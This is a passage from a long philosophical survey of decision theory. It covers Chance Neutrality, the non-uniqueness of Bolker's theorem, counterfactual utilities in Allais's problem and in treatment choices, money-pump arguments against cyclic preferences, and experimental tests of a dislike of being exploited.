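The Principal Principle sets the two probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8. Chance Neutrality lets us replace "£1,000 from the lottery" with "£1,000", and likewise for £0. The value of the lottery is then the average of the values of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but deny that rationality requires Chance Neutrality. They describe a mountaineer, Ann, who doesn't want to die but thinks that a climb with no danger is hardly worth doing. She wants real danger and not just excitement, since she would value an equally exciting simulation much less, and she is proud of controlling her fear because the danger is real. Stefánsson and Bradley object that redescribing her outcomes as "conquering a worthwhile mountain" and "conquering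 a worthless one" would preserve Chance Neutrality only formally, since the risk is what makes a mountain worthwhile to Ann. They prefer to include the chances in the outcomes explicitly. On this view, von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula applies to agents who don't care what the chances were, but caring about them doesn't make an agent irrational.

### What Bolker's theorem leaves open

Savage's theorem yields a unique set of probabilities. Bolker's usually doesn't, as a small example shows, although his theorem itself needs infinitely many propositions. Suppose that things can turn out well, middling or badly:

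| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Alternative probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Alternative desirability | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

"Good or middling" is worth 0.5 on the original numbers and 0.4 on the alternative ones, "good or bad" is worth 0 on both, and "middling or bad" is worth −0.5 or about −0.67. Both sets rank all seven propositions we can build from the three possibilities in the same order. So we can't tell from the agent's preferences whether she gives the good result a probability of a third or a half.

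The alternative numbers come from multiplying each probability by 1 + ½ × desirability and dividing the desirability by the same factor. If there were no limit to how bad things could be, the factor would be negative for some propositions, and probabilities can't be negative. Bolker showed that the probabilities are unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Mongin and Baccelli find this condition artificial, and object that it restricts the numbers when it ought to restrict the preferences. James Joyce's alternative remedy is to start with a second ranking of propositions by how probable the agent thinks they are. This works, but gives up the traditional aim of deriving both beliefs and desires from preferences alone.

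The theorem also excludes some things one might want in a theory of choice. It gives every proposition in the ranking a probability above zero, which is awkward for game theory, where players have to consider what they would do after moves they are certain nobody will make. And it requires every proposition to be divisible into more specific ones. Weirich conceives of outcomes as complete possible worlds, which aren't divisible, so Bolker's ranking can't include them.

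### What would have happened otherwise

Bradley and Stefánsson note that Jeffrey's theory, as usually applied, doesn't accommodate Allais's choices. If "she wins nothing" has a single desirability, what the agent turned down makes no difference. They therefore add counterfactual propositions, which are about what would have been true if something else had been true.

In their model, a possibility is a list of worlds. The first is the actual world, and the others are the worlds that would have been actual under each supposition of interest, such as "she chose the other option". A proposition is a set of these lists. "She wins nothing, and would have been guaranteed a prize if she had chosen differently" is therefore a proposition like any other, with its own probability and desirability. It can be less desirable than "she wins nothing, and wouldn't have been guaranteed a prize even if she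 had chosen differently".

They use a version of Allais's problem with 100 lottery tickets and much smaller sums:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| First choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| Second choice, safe | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |
| Second choice, risky | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |

Most people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Suppose that an agent values each result at its amount in pounds, except that winning nothing after passing up a guaranteed prize is worth −1,000. The risky option in the first choice is then worth 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399, just less than the safe option's 2,400. In the second choice, the risky option is worth 825 and the safe one 816. She therefore maximises desirability by choosing as most people do. Any value below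 −900 would give the same result, so she needs only moderate regret. Many agents who make Allais's original choices, which involve millions of francs, would need stronger regret.

The arithmetic is the same as for any other redescription with a regret penalty. The advantage is that the agent only has to rank propositions that could be true, so she doesn't have to rank an option that yields this unfortunate combination on every ticket. Her preferences about counterfactual propositions have to satisfy Bolker's axioms, as do her other preferences.

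### Getting expected utility back

Bradley and Stefánsson also work out what else an agent must accept for her desirabilities to be ordinary expected utilities. They represent an option as a conjunction of conditionals, such as "if ticket 1 came up she would get nothing, and if one of tickets 2–34 came up she would get £2,500". Her desirabilities are expected utilities if the value of such a conjunction is always the probability-weighted average of the values of each result together with the state in which it occurs.

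Given a standard assumption about conditionals, they prove that this holds if and only if she satisfies two conditions. One, which they call prospect actualism, is that once what happens is settled, what would have happened otherwise makes no difference to her. Broome expresses the thought behind it by asking how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

The usual redescription is an attempt to respect this thought. Suppose someone who eats at home minds that the local restaurant would have served her a better meal. If we include her regret in the description of the evening, the counterfactual meal has no further effect on the evening's value. Bradley and Stefánsson warn against including the counterfactual itself. If the description of the actual world includes the fact that the restaurant would have served a better meal, it contradicts any combination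 in which the restaurant would have served a worse one, and we again face the problem of the impossible cells.

The second condition requires that what actually happens be probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. This is a condition on her beliefs, so redescribing her evening cannot satisfy it. Suppose that a prize is in one of two boxes and that she thinks each equally likely. The probability that the box she opens is empty is ½, and so is the probability that she would have found the prize in the other one. If these were independent, the probability that both are true would be ¼. But she knows that they are true or false together, so the probability is ½, and it would be absurd to call her irrational for knowing this.

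They also give an equivalent set of conditions that includes separability, their name for what independence and the sure-thing principle have in common. Here it means that the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another. They show that even this condition, which seems to concern only desires, requires the agent to treat what would happen in different states as probabilistically independent. They conclude that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility.

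A follower of Savage will probably be unmoved. They would treat the location of the prize as the state of the world and work out the expected utility of opening each box. Savage's axioms don't include the probability that one box would have held the prize, given that the other is empty. The implausible condition appears only when we translate his theory into a language where agents assign probabilities to counterfactuals. Bradley and Stefánsson anticipate part of this reply. They answer that restricting their definition to completely specific results would narrow the scope of their theorems without refuting them. They add that a theory restricted to cases without such dependencies couldn't handle Allais's agent.

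### Is the framework too specific?

Mongin and Baccelli agree that rationality doesn't require everyone to maximise expected utility, but they think the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is the wrong standard for judging the matter. They criticise Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, and much of their criticism also applies to his work with Stefánsson.

Jeffrey's followers say his theory makes weaker demands than Savage's. Mongin and Baccelli reply that Bolker's conditions on the set of propositions are so strong that essentially only one mathematical structure meets them. Savage's conditions are strong too, since he needs infinitely many states. But other theorists have reached the same conclusion from different starting points, including Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, whose 1963 theorem works with finitely many states. Bolker's theorem has hardly any such alternatives, and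 its finite versions lose uniqueness. Mongin and Baccelli also see no reason to accept Impartiality except that the proof needs it. Bolker and Jeffrey admitted this weakness, although they might have said the same of one of Savage's axioms.

If conditionals are added, someone has to show that the enlarged set of propositions still meets Bolker's conditions, or his theorem won't apply to it. Mongin and Baccelli also point out that the definition of expected utility refers to one particular set of probabilities and desirabilities. If other numbers represent the same preferences, as in the table of good, middling and bad results, the equation may hold for one set and fail for the other. It is then unclear whether the agent maximises expected utility.

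This is a serious problem for any claim about how much expected utility theory adds to Jeffrey's theory, but it matters less for Allais's agent. Her preferences are consistent with maximising desirability if at least one set of numbers fits them, and the example with £2,400 provides one. The proof in the other direction, from axioms about her preferences to numbers that measure what she wants, remains in doubt.

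### Patients, harm and three lotteries

Statisticians have recently had a similar dispute about counterfactual utilities in medical decisions. These utilities depend both on what happened to the patient and on what would have happened under the other treatments.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that such utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In their simplest example, option A gives a 60% chance of $100. Option B gives a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of a further lottery, which pays $100 with probability 0.2. The overall chance of winning is 60% in both. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and that the agent takes 10% off the value of every lottery because she dislikes uncertainty. A is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while B is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.531, because she discounts the further lottery twice. This violates the classical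 theory's assumption about lotteries over lotteries. But an agent can care about what another treatment would have done without discounting each stage of a gamble.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a more direct problem, that of intransitivity. They imagine three ways of treating a patient with latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible results from 1, the worst, to 6:

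| | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1: death (probability 1/6) | 4: still latent (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2: resistance to strong drugs (1/2) | 5: cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3: resistance to weak drugs (5/6) | 6: cure without side effects (1/6) |

A doctor who wants to avoid harm switches to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to make the patient better off as worse off. No trial can show how one patient would have done under two treatments, but trial results limit what share of patients could do better under one than the other. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics are worse than no treatment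 for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so she ends up with a treatment she would reject if she compared it directly with no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by the expected utility of their actual results. If we use the numbers 1 to 6 as utilities, all three treatments are worth 3.5. With other utilities their values might differ, but there could never be a cycle, because each treatment has the same expected utility whatever we compare it with. They also note that the doctor's rule depends only on how many patients do better or worse, and not on how much better or worse they do.

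Koch and colleagues, writing in 2026, reply that the axioms hold as long as we apply them to the right outcomes. Their simplest example has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- a pays 2, 4 or 9
- b pays 1, 6 or 8
- c pays 3, 5 or 7

Each lottery has an average prize of 5. An agent chooses between two of them at a time, with separate draws, and cares only about getting more than the other lottery would have paid. Getting more is worth 1 to her, and anything else is worth 0.

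When she compares a with b, there are nine equally likely pairs of prizes. The 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, and the 9 beats all three of b's prizes, so a wins in five of the nine pairs. b beats c in five pairs, because the 6 beats two of c's prizes and the 8 beats all three. c beats a in five pairs, because the 3 beats one of a's prizes and the 5 and the 7 beat two each. So she prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

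If outcomes are just the prizes she receives, this is a cycle. But if an outcome also includes what the other lottery would have paid, choosing a when the alternative is b is a different prospect from choosing a when the alternative is c. The first is worth 5/9 and the second 4/9. There are six such prospects, three worth 5/9 and three worth 4/9, and that ranking has no cycle.

Koch and colleagues prove the general result by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to these finer outcomes, each of which lists the agent's decision and what every available option would yield. An agent's preferences over all lotteries between such outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if she maximises the expected value of a counterfactual utility function. If her preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, under which only the result of the chosen option matters, this function reduces to the standard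 kind. The fifth axiom resembles Bradley and Stefánsson's prospect actualism, but Koch and colleagues don't need to add a condition on her beliefs.

Both sides are right about their own outcomes. The agent's pairwise choices between the lotteries still form a cycle under the finer description, just as Maurice's did after "home" was split. Koch and colleagues suggest choosing the best of three treatments by comparing all three at once, which guarantees a ranking. For example, we could score each tuberculosis treatment by the expected number of rivals it beats. If the results are independent, no treatment scores about 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. But if only the first two were available, strong antibiotics would beat no treatment by 7/12 to 5/12. Adding weak antibiotics, the lowest-scoring option, would therefore reverse the doctor's ranking of the other two.

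Gelman and Mikhaeil propose a different repair, at least when the result of a treatment is as random as the spin of a revolver's cylinder. They average over the randomness before comparing the options. The safer of their two rounds of Russian roulette then ranks higher, with a survival rate of 6/7 against 5/6. Koch and colleagues object that the original utilities are defined only for life and death, and that we can extend them to survival rates in many ways. One natural formula, which agrees with the original utilities whenever life or death is certain, still favours the more dangerous round.

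Koch and colleagues' theorem comes closer than the others to restoring the claim that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, but it requires her to have a great many preferences. She has to rank policies that nobody could carry out, such as giving a drug to exactly those patients whom it would save. She also has to compare choices made in different populations. If she only ranks policies within one population, we can add the same amount, however large, to the utility of every result for patients whom the drug would kill without changing her ranking, so we can't tell whether she thinks a death that the drug causes is worse than one it would have prevented. In an appendix, Koch and colleagues trace a version of this problem to Savage's missing options. If a state specifies what each treatment would do for the patient, and the outcome records this too, there are no constant acts.

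These preferences are hard to elicit, but they don't involve contradictions, since a drug could in principle go to exactly the patients it would save. Fairness remains a problem. Koch and colleagues allow policies that choose at random, and their axioms imply that the value of an even chance of picking Abbie or Ben is halfway between the value of picking Abbie and the value of picking Ben. Machina's mother thinks that policy, a fair toss, is better than picking either one outright.

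## Whether a dislike of being exploited defeats money-pump arguments

A proof from axioms persuades only people who accept the axioms. To persuade everyone else, decision theorists often use money pumps, in which someone who breaks an axiom pays for something she could have kept for free. But if she dislikes being exploited, she may refuse to pay.

### The dean's three contracts

The first money pump in print dates from 1955. A woman holds contract A, a full professorship with a salary of $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gets a better title for only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more, and that outweighs the better title.

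The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

This works only if she doesn't think ahead. Suppose she knows about all three offers and knows that the dean will leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the third offer, since she prefers A to B. Accepting the second would therefore leave her with A and $60 less, while refusing it would leave her with C and $20 less. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, she accepts the first, pays $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, and stops. Decision theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction.

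The dean could keep his plans to himself, but Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. The pump can prove that something is wrong with the professor's preferences only if she knows as much as the dean does.

### Pumps that survive foresight

In 1997 Rabinowicz discovered that a persistent exploiter can exploit even an agent with foresight. Suppose the dean makes one offer on each of three days, and if she refuses an offer, he repeats it the next day. On the last day she will accept whatever swap he offers, because she prefers the new contract and there are no later offers to consider.

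On day 2, if she has already made one swap, accepting leads to three swaps in total and refusing leads to two. She prefers A less $60 to B less $40, so she accepts. If she hasn't made any swaps by day 2, accepting leads to two swaps and refusing leads to one. She prefers B less $40 to C less $20, so she accepts then as well. On day 1 she is therefore choosing between three swaps and two, and she accepts, knowing that she will pay the full $60.

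Gustafsson objects that this argument assumes the professor would still trust herself to choose rationally on day 2 if she had just chosen irrationally on day 1, and it isn't obvious that she should. He and Rabinowicz published a pump in 2020 that avoids the problem by putting the payment at the start. The professor again begins with contract A.

| | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
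| Node 1 | She gets A minus a penny | She goes on to node 2 |
| Node 2 | She gets B | She goes on to node 3 |
| Node 3 | She gets C | She keeps A |

At node 3 she would choose C over A. At node 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would choose B. So at node 1 she is choosing between A minus a penny and B. She prefers A to B by more than a penny, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer.

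Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so she never needs to trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could reach node 3 without choosing irrationally. She would take C there. But she prefers B to C, so declining B at node 2 was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out declining at node 1.

Losing a penny does her little harm, but a longer series of the same kind can cost her over $1,000,000, provided her preferences among the contracts stay the same when the same sum of money is added to each. Paying at node 1 is sensible given her preferences, so Gustafsson faults the preferences themselves, because they prevent her from carrying out the plan of declining each time.

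### What changes if she minds

Now suppose the professor hates being exploited, and would rather have B than "A minus a penny, after being worked on". Her choices at nodes 2 and 3 are the same as before, so she still expects to get B if she declines at node 1. But she now prefers B to paying, so she declines, takes B at node 2, and pays the dean nothing.

The money-pump argument relies on the assumption that A minus a penny is worth the same to her however she gets it. Without that assumption, whether she pays depends on how much she dislikes being exploited. Suppose that in an ordinary choice she would pay up to $50 to have A rather than B. Avoiding exploitation must then be worth more than $49.99 to her, or she will pay the penny despite her dislike. So a mild dislike protects her only if her preference for A over B is weak.

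She also ends up with B, when she could have had A by declining every offer. Gustafsson doesn't count this as a fault in itself, because he thinks doing so would condemn everybody. Suppose a trader keeps offering you more money, without end. If you stop at some point, you keep what you have, but if you never stop, he takes it all back and charges you a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, so even someone with perfectly ordinary preferences has to do worse than she could have done. Gustafsson therefore sees a sign of irrationality only when someone pays for what she could have kept for free, and the professor hasn't done that.

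An agent's dislike of being exploited can stop a money pump, but it doesn't remove the cycle in her preferences. When nobody is exploiting her, she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her dislike gives us no reason to think that those preferences are rational.

Maurice's defence was more thorough, because splitting "home" in two left him with no cycle. We might not be able to build a pump for him, since he can never choose between "home instead of Rome" and mountaineering. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about looking like a coward, but not about what the alternative was. Maurice could face a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without looking like a coward, perhaps because he climbed the same mountain last week. He has a cycle that we can pump if he would still rather go mountaineering, but not if he would rather stay at home.

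A defender of transitivity therefore faces a dilemma. If he lists only titles, salaries and money, the professor's preferences are cyclic and the pump applies, but he may omit something she cares about and so wrongly predict that she will pay. If he includes everything she cares about, she may refuse to pay, or her preferences may no longer be cyclic.

### Is it a sunk cost?

Gustafsson leaves the exploitation out of the outcomes because he thinks it is irrational to care intrinsically about being pumped. His reason is that the victim can no longer avoid the loss. This holds for the last of the dean's $20 offers, but at node 1 of the later pump the professor hasn't lost anything yet.

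He answers that she can't be pumped at nodes 2 and 3, so her dislike makes no difference there, and she will end up with B if she goes on. She already knows at node 1 that she won't keep A for free. She should therefore treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk, and compare A minus a penny with B as if she had never been offered A for free.

How convincing this is depends on what she dislikes. She might dislike giving money to a schemer. The penny is still hers at node 1, so it isn't a sunk cost, and refusing to hand it over seems no less reasonable than refusing the rigged £20.

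But a dislike of schemers won't protect her cyclic preferences in general. Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which her preferences make her pay, since he thinks that whether she is rational can't depend on which situations she happens to meet. We could replace the dean with a badly designed website that offers the same three choices by accident, so that she has nobody to be angry with. The payment doesn't have to be money. It could be anything that makes A slightly worse, such as a delay to her first day in the job. She would then accept the slightly worse contract when she could have had the original.

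To resist the website as well, she has to mind getting a worse version of something she could have had, regardless of who benefits. Gustafsson's argument is more plausible here, because nothing she does at node 1 will get her the better version, given what she would do later. But he accepts that Machina's mother may care whether a child got the treat fairly, and that is a fact about the past too. He therefore has to judge which facts about the past are worth caring about, and he admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who thinks it reasonable to mind turning down a sure gain in Allais's problem can judge differently, and the money pump gives her no reason to change her mind.

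### Exploitable but not irrational

Rabinowicz accepts that money pumps work against people with foresight but doubts that they prove anyone irrational. He thinks we should also ask whether a preference is well grounded, and that cyclic preferences can be well grounded.

In an example he takes from Schumm, someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas-tree ornaments, X, Y and Z. Each contains a red, a blue and a green ball, and she can't tell similar shades of a colour apart. Between X and Y, she sees a difference only in the blue balls, and Y's is nicer. Between Y and Z, she sees a difference only in the green balls, and Z's is nicer. Between Z and X, she sees a difference only in the red balls, and X's is nicer. So she prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, with a good reason each time.

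He compares such people with someone who expects to be brainwashed. Suppose she now thinks rain on Sunday is 80% likely, but knows that by tomorrow a brainwasher will have convinced her it is only 20% likely. A bookmaker who deals in tickets that pay £1 if it rains tells her that tomorrow, whatever she does today, he will offer her 25p for one, and she would have to pay him the £1 if it rained. She knows she will accept, because she will then think the promise costs her only 20p.

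Today he offers to sell her a ticket for 75p. She can't prevent tomorrow's sale, and the ticket is worth 80p to her now, so she buys it. The two tickets cancel out, and she loses 50p whether or not it rains. But she isn't irrational today, because she has good reason to distrust the opinion she will have tomorrow.

The comparison is imperfect because this person's beliefs change overnight, while the professor's preferences stay the same. Gustafsson makes a similar point about people who do badly together because they want different things. The professor wants the same things at every node as she did at the start, so it is more surprising that she can't coordinate with herself. Rabinowicz is still right that the pump doesn't address the reasons behind her preferences, and anyone who finds those reasons good might accept being exploitable as a consequence of having those preferences.

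### A Humean without pumps

Mamou defended the Humean against Broome by claiming that any description of a decision problem is assumed to include everything the agent cares about. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this solution elegant but argues that it conflicts with money-pump arguments. A Humean who adopts it must either accept Broome's conclusions or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

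When the professor picks one of two contracts, their titles and salaries may be all that matters to her. But the dean's series of offers is a new decision problem, in which she might also care who is profiting from her. The pump counts against her preferences only if we assume that she doesn't care about this. If she says that she does, a Humean can't tell her to stop, and the pump fails. Anyone who does tell her to stop is imposing the sort of requirement that Broome thought we needed.

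Filipović concludes that neither option is good for the Humean. Giving up money pumps may be a smaller loss than it sounds, because they would still work against people who don't mind how they came by a contract. There are also other ways to defend the axioms. Filipović mentions in his 2024 article that some theorists appeal to their intuitive plausibility, and that Broome compares them to the laws of logic. But neither defence will persuade people who find transitivity no more plausible than their own cyclic preferences, and money pumps were supposed to work on those people.

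The argument about advanced AI systems depends on the same assumption. Grace expected incoherent systems to come under pressure to become coherent, while Shah's construction let utility depend on whole histories. If a system wants only to have followed a certain policy, and that policy has it pay $60 to cycle through the dean's three contracts, it has lost nothing it cares about. A money pump can put pressure on a system's preferences only if we decide beforehand what those preferences are about and keep to that decision.

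### Paying to keep a hundred million

People who violate independence are vulnerable too. Rhoda, for example, is cautious and so prefers P1, the sure 100 million francs in Allais's table, to Q1. But she prefers the lottery L, which gives a 10/11 chance of 500 million, to a sure 100 million. Suppose she owns P1. A trader tells her that someone will soon draw one of the 100 balls and announce only whether it is among balls 1–11. If it is, he will offer to swap her 100 million for L. He will go away if she pays him a fee now.

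Rhoda knows she would accept the swap, so if she doesn't pay the fee, she in effect has Q1. By Buchak's formula, Q1 is worth 0.9901, compared with 1 for a sure 100 million. If her utility is proportional to money up to 100 million, she will therefore pay up to 990,000 francs to keep the 100 million she already has, which she could have kept for free by turning down the swap.

Another person might make both of Allais's choices but prefer a sure 100 million to L. The trader can exploit her by starting her off with Q2. If the ball is among the first 11, she will want to swap L for a sure 100 million, and that swap would turn Q2 into P2. She prefers Q2 to P2, so she pays the trader not to offer her the swap. Gustafsson also builds a more elaborate pump that works against anyone who makes Allais's choices, whatever they think of L.

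In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond argued for independence without relying on a trader. As Gustafsson states it, Hammond's main assumption is that an agent follows a plan if and only if she would pick its prospect in a single choice among the prospects of all the plans available to her. Hammond applies this at every node, so the agent must carry out the plan that looked best at the start and also judge each node by what is still possible there.

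Before the draw, Rhoda can plan to refuse the swap, which leads to P1, or to accept it, which leads to Q1. She prefers P1, so she should follow the plan of refusing. If the ball is among the first 11, only L and a sure 100 million remain, and she prefers L, so she should accept the swap, which she can't do while following that plan. An agent can always meet Hammond's demand only if her preference between L and the sure 100 million matches her preference between Q1 and P1, as independence requires.

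### Risks that are over

Mark Machina rejects the idea that we should judge a node only by what is still possible. Suppose the mother's coin has landed heads, so that Abbie should get the treat. If the mother ignored that toss, she would prefer tossing again to giving the treat to either child, and she would want another toss after that one too. A sensible mother gives the treat to Abbie, because Ben has had his chance.

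Rhoda could reason the same way. After she learns that the ball is among the first 11, she could keep giving weight to the other 89, even though none of them can come up. Keeping her 100 million would still be worth 1 to her, and swapping it for L would still be worth 0.9901. She would refuse the swap and wouldn't need to pay the trader to go away.

Gustafsson handles the mother's case by changing the outcomes, so that "Abbie gets the treat fairly" differs from "Abbie gets the treat unfairly". Once the coin has landed, the mother can have the fair outcome by giving Abbie the treat, so she can judge her options by what is still possible and has no reason to toss again. Rhoda's outcomes are still sums of money, but results that are no longer possible affect how she weighs those sums, so in her case Machina has changed the rule of choice.

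We could also try to redescribe Rhoda's outcomes, for instance by distinguishing "100 million, having taken no risk" from the same sum won in a gamble. But this is harder to justify than in the mother's case, because the fair toss actually took place, while the 89 balls are only ones that might have been drawn. Gustafsson objects that Machina shows only that an option's value can depend on what the agent did earlier, not that it can depend on what she could have chosen and didn't. This doesn't refute Machina, since people do care about what might have been, but it does mean that the reasonableness of the mother's preference lends little support to Rhoda's.

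### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Ned McClennen recommends being resolute, which means carrying out a plan even when one would choose differently without it. A resolute professor plans to decline all three offers and keeps contract A. She does better than the professor who merely dislikes being exploited and ended up with B. A resolute Rhoda plans to refuse the swap and keeps her 100 million without paying a fee.

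When a resolute person reaches node 3 and would rather have C, it is less clear what goes on in her mind. Gustafsson distinguishes six possibilities and objects to all of them.

| What happens when she adopts a plan | What this changes | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it even if she prefers not to | The rule of choice | She takes what she wants less, all things considered |
| She starts to prefer each step of it | Her preferences | If she has to give up her cycle, the pump has made its point |
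| She becomes unable to depart from it | Her options | The original problem didn't include this option |
| She gains a second-order preference for being steadfast | Her motives | Her ordinary preferences should already include it |
| She cares about having stuck to it | The outcomes | A past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone |
| She follows it unless she prefers not to | The rule of choice, but only where she has no preference | It doesn't help with a cycle |

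If adopting a plan could change what the professor wants or is able to do, the dean could charge her for adopting it. Odysseus, for example, could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied, and someone could have charged him for the rope. If the price is high enough, the professor won't pay it, and she faces the original money pump again.

The last row of the table matters for people who can't compare two options. Suppose someone can't compare a job in a museum with one in a school. She swaps the museum job for the school job, then swaps the school job for the museum job at slightly lower pay. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up in her original job with lower pay. She can avoid this by planning not to end up with the worse museum job and sticking to the plan unless she prefers something else. Gustafsson replies that by the second swap she can't get the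 better museum job back, so she no longer has a reason to refuse the worse one. But she has no reason to accept it either, so following the plan is a harmless way to decide.

Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he doesn't think that rationality requires resoluteness. He suggests that rationality applies to each action separately, not to the series as a whole.

### What is so bad about being pumped?

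Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks by what standard the victim of a money pump has done badly. Decision theorists usually judge an agent's choices by her preferences among outcomes, and Thoma argues that the case against cyclic preferences fails by that standard. The professor, for example, prefers A to A less $60. But whichever of the three contracts she holds, she prefers another of them, so any outcome would look like a mistake.

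In Thoma's view, the pump seems convincing because we are really thinking about more basic desires, for simple things an outcome contains. The professor wants money and a good title. After three swaps she has the same title, the same salary and $60 less, so she has satisfied her desire for money less without satisfying any other desire more.

A dislike of being exploited could be another of these basic desires. It would make being pumped worse than losing $60, and so give her a stronger reason to avoid it. But it wouldn't require her to give up her cyclic preferences. As Thoma notes, she could instead act against her preferences at a crucial moment, or change them until the dean has gone. Gustafsson thinks her need to change them already proves that something was wrong with them. Thoma thinks she has to give up the cycle only if she also wants her dispositions to choose to be stable, both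 over time and across situations, because either alternative would frustrate that desire. Thoma reaches the same conclusion about the sure-thing principle.

In a 2020 article that Gustafsson discusses, she raised a related objection to the pump against people like Rhoda. Backward induction makes sense if Rhoda aims at each moment to get the prospect she most prefers among those still open. Criticising her for paying the fee makes sense if she aims to do well by the prospects she had at the start. When the trader offers her L, she should accept if she has the first aim and refuse if she has the second.

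Gustafsson replies that the two aims never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, so the conflict is a fault in Rhoda and not in the argument. But he assumes that a rational person must have both aims. If Rhoda cares only about the prospects still open to her, she has no reason to regret the fee. If she cares only about the prospects she had at the start, she will refuse the swap and never pay the fee.

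## How to tell whether an agent really has such a preference

The professor who hates being exploited can turn down the dean's first offer and pay nothing. But anyone whose preferences form a cycle could claim to hate exploitation, whether or not it was true. If the only evidence for the professor's dislike is that it would make her choices consistent, her claim is no better than an excuse, so we need independent evidence.

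### What an excuse can't do

Suppose a salesman falsely tells Nadia that the price of a £200 phone will go up in ten minutes, and she walks out of the shop. She says she won't buy from someone who tries to manipulate her. This may be true, or she may have had doubts about spending £200 and preferred a more dignified explanation.

One way to tell is to see whether she will pay to avoid him. If she goes to another shop and buys the same phone for £215, she had no doubts about the phone, and avoiding the salesman was worth at least £15 to her. If a price of £230 at the second shop would have sent her back to him, avoiding him was worth less than £30 to her.

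We can also use these limits to predict her other choices. She should pay £10 extra to avoid a similar salesman, but not £40. If she thinks there is only an even chance that a salesman is lying, avoiding him should be worth between £7.50 and £15 to her. If her choices keep contradicting these predictions, a stable dislike of manipulation doesn't explain them. The amount may reasonably vary, since a lie about a medicine is worse than a lie about a phone, but we need evidence for each exception.

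We can also offer Nadia the same phone at the same price without the salesman. If she won't buy it for £200 from a vending machine either, he wasn't her reason for refusing. This comparison is fair only if nothing else changes. A lying salesman may be a sign of a faulty phone, so she needs to know that both phones are equally good.

Someone who pays extra for a mug made on a Tuesday could pass all of these tests. The tests can show that a person wants something, but a follower of Broome would still have to ask whether it is reasonable to want it.

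### A person or a die

Experimenters have mostly used the last method, changing the circumstance while keeping the money the same. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared how people responded to offers from other participants and to offers generated at random. People accepted unequal offers more often when they were generated at random. Someone who cared only about the two sums of money, including how unequal they were, would respond the same way to a given offer whichever source it came from.

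A simple model shows how to turn such responses into a measurement. Suppose that a responder is offered £x out of £100. Each pound by which the other player's share exceeds hers bothers her as much as losing a pounds, and accepting an unequal offer that a person chose costs her a further m. Rejecting is worth 0. The lowest offers she will accept are then

from chance: 100a/(1 + 2a)

from a person: (100a + m)/(1 + 2a).

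If a is 0.1 and m is 20, she accepts about £8.33 or more from chance and £25 or more from a person. The difference, £16.67, is less than m because the £25 offer is also less unequal. If she doesn't know who made the offer and thinks the two sources equally likely, she should accept anything above £16.67. An experimenter could estimate a and m from her first two answers and check them against the third.

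Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000) argue in *Testing Theories of Fairness* that two features of Blount's experiment make its results harder to interpret. Participants who faced human offers had to decide both what they would propose and what they would accept before learning their role, whereas those who faced random offers didn't have to imagine being the proposer. Someone who has just decided to offer half may be more offended by an offer of a fifth. Also, in one treatment, participants were supposed to believe that other people had made the offers, but the experimenters had made them, and some participants may have guessed this.

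Falk and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. Two players, A and B, each start with 12 points. A can take up to 6 points from B or give her up to 6, and the experimenters triple any gift. B can then give points back to A or spend points to punish him, and he loses 3 points for each one she spends. If A takes 6 points, for example, he has 18 and B has 6. She can then spend all 6 to leave them both with nothing.

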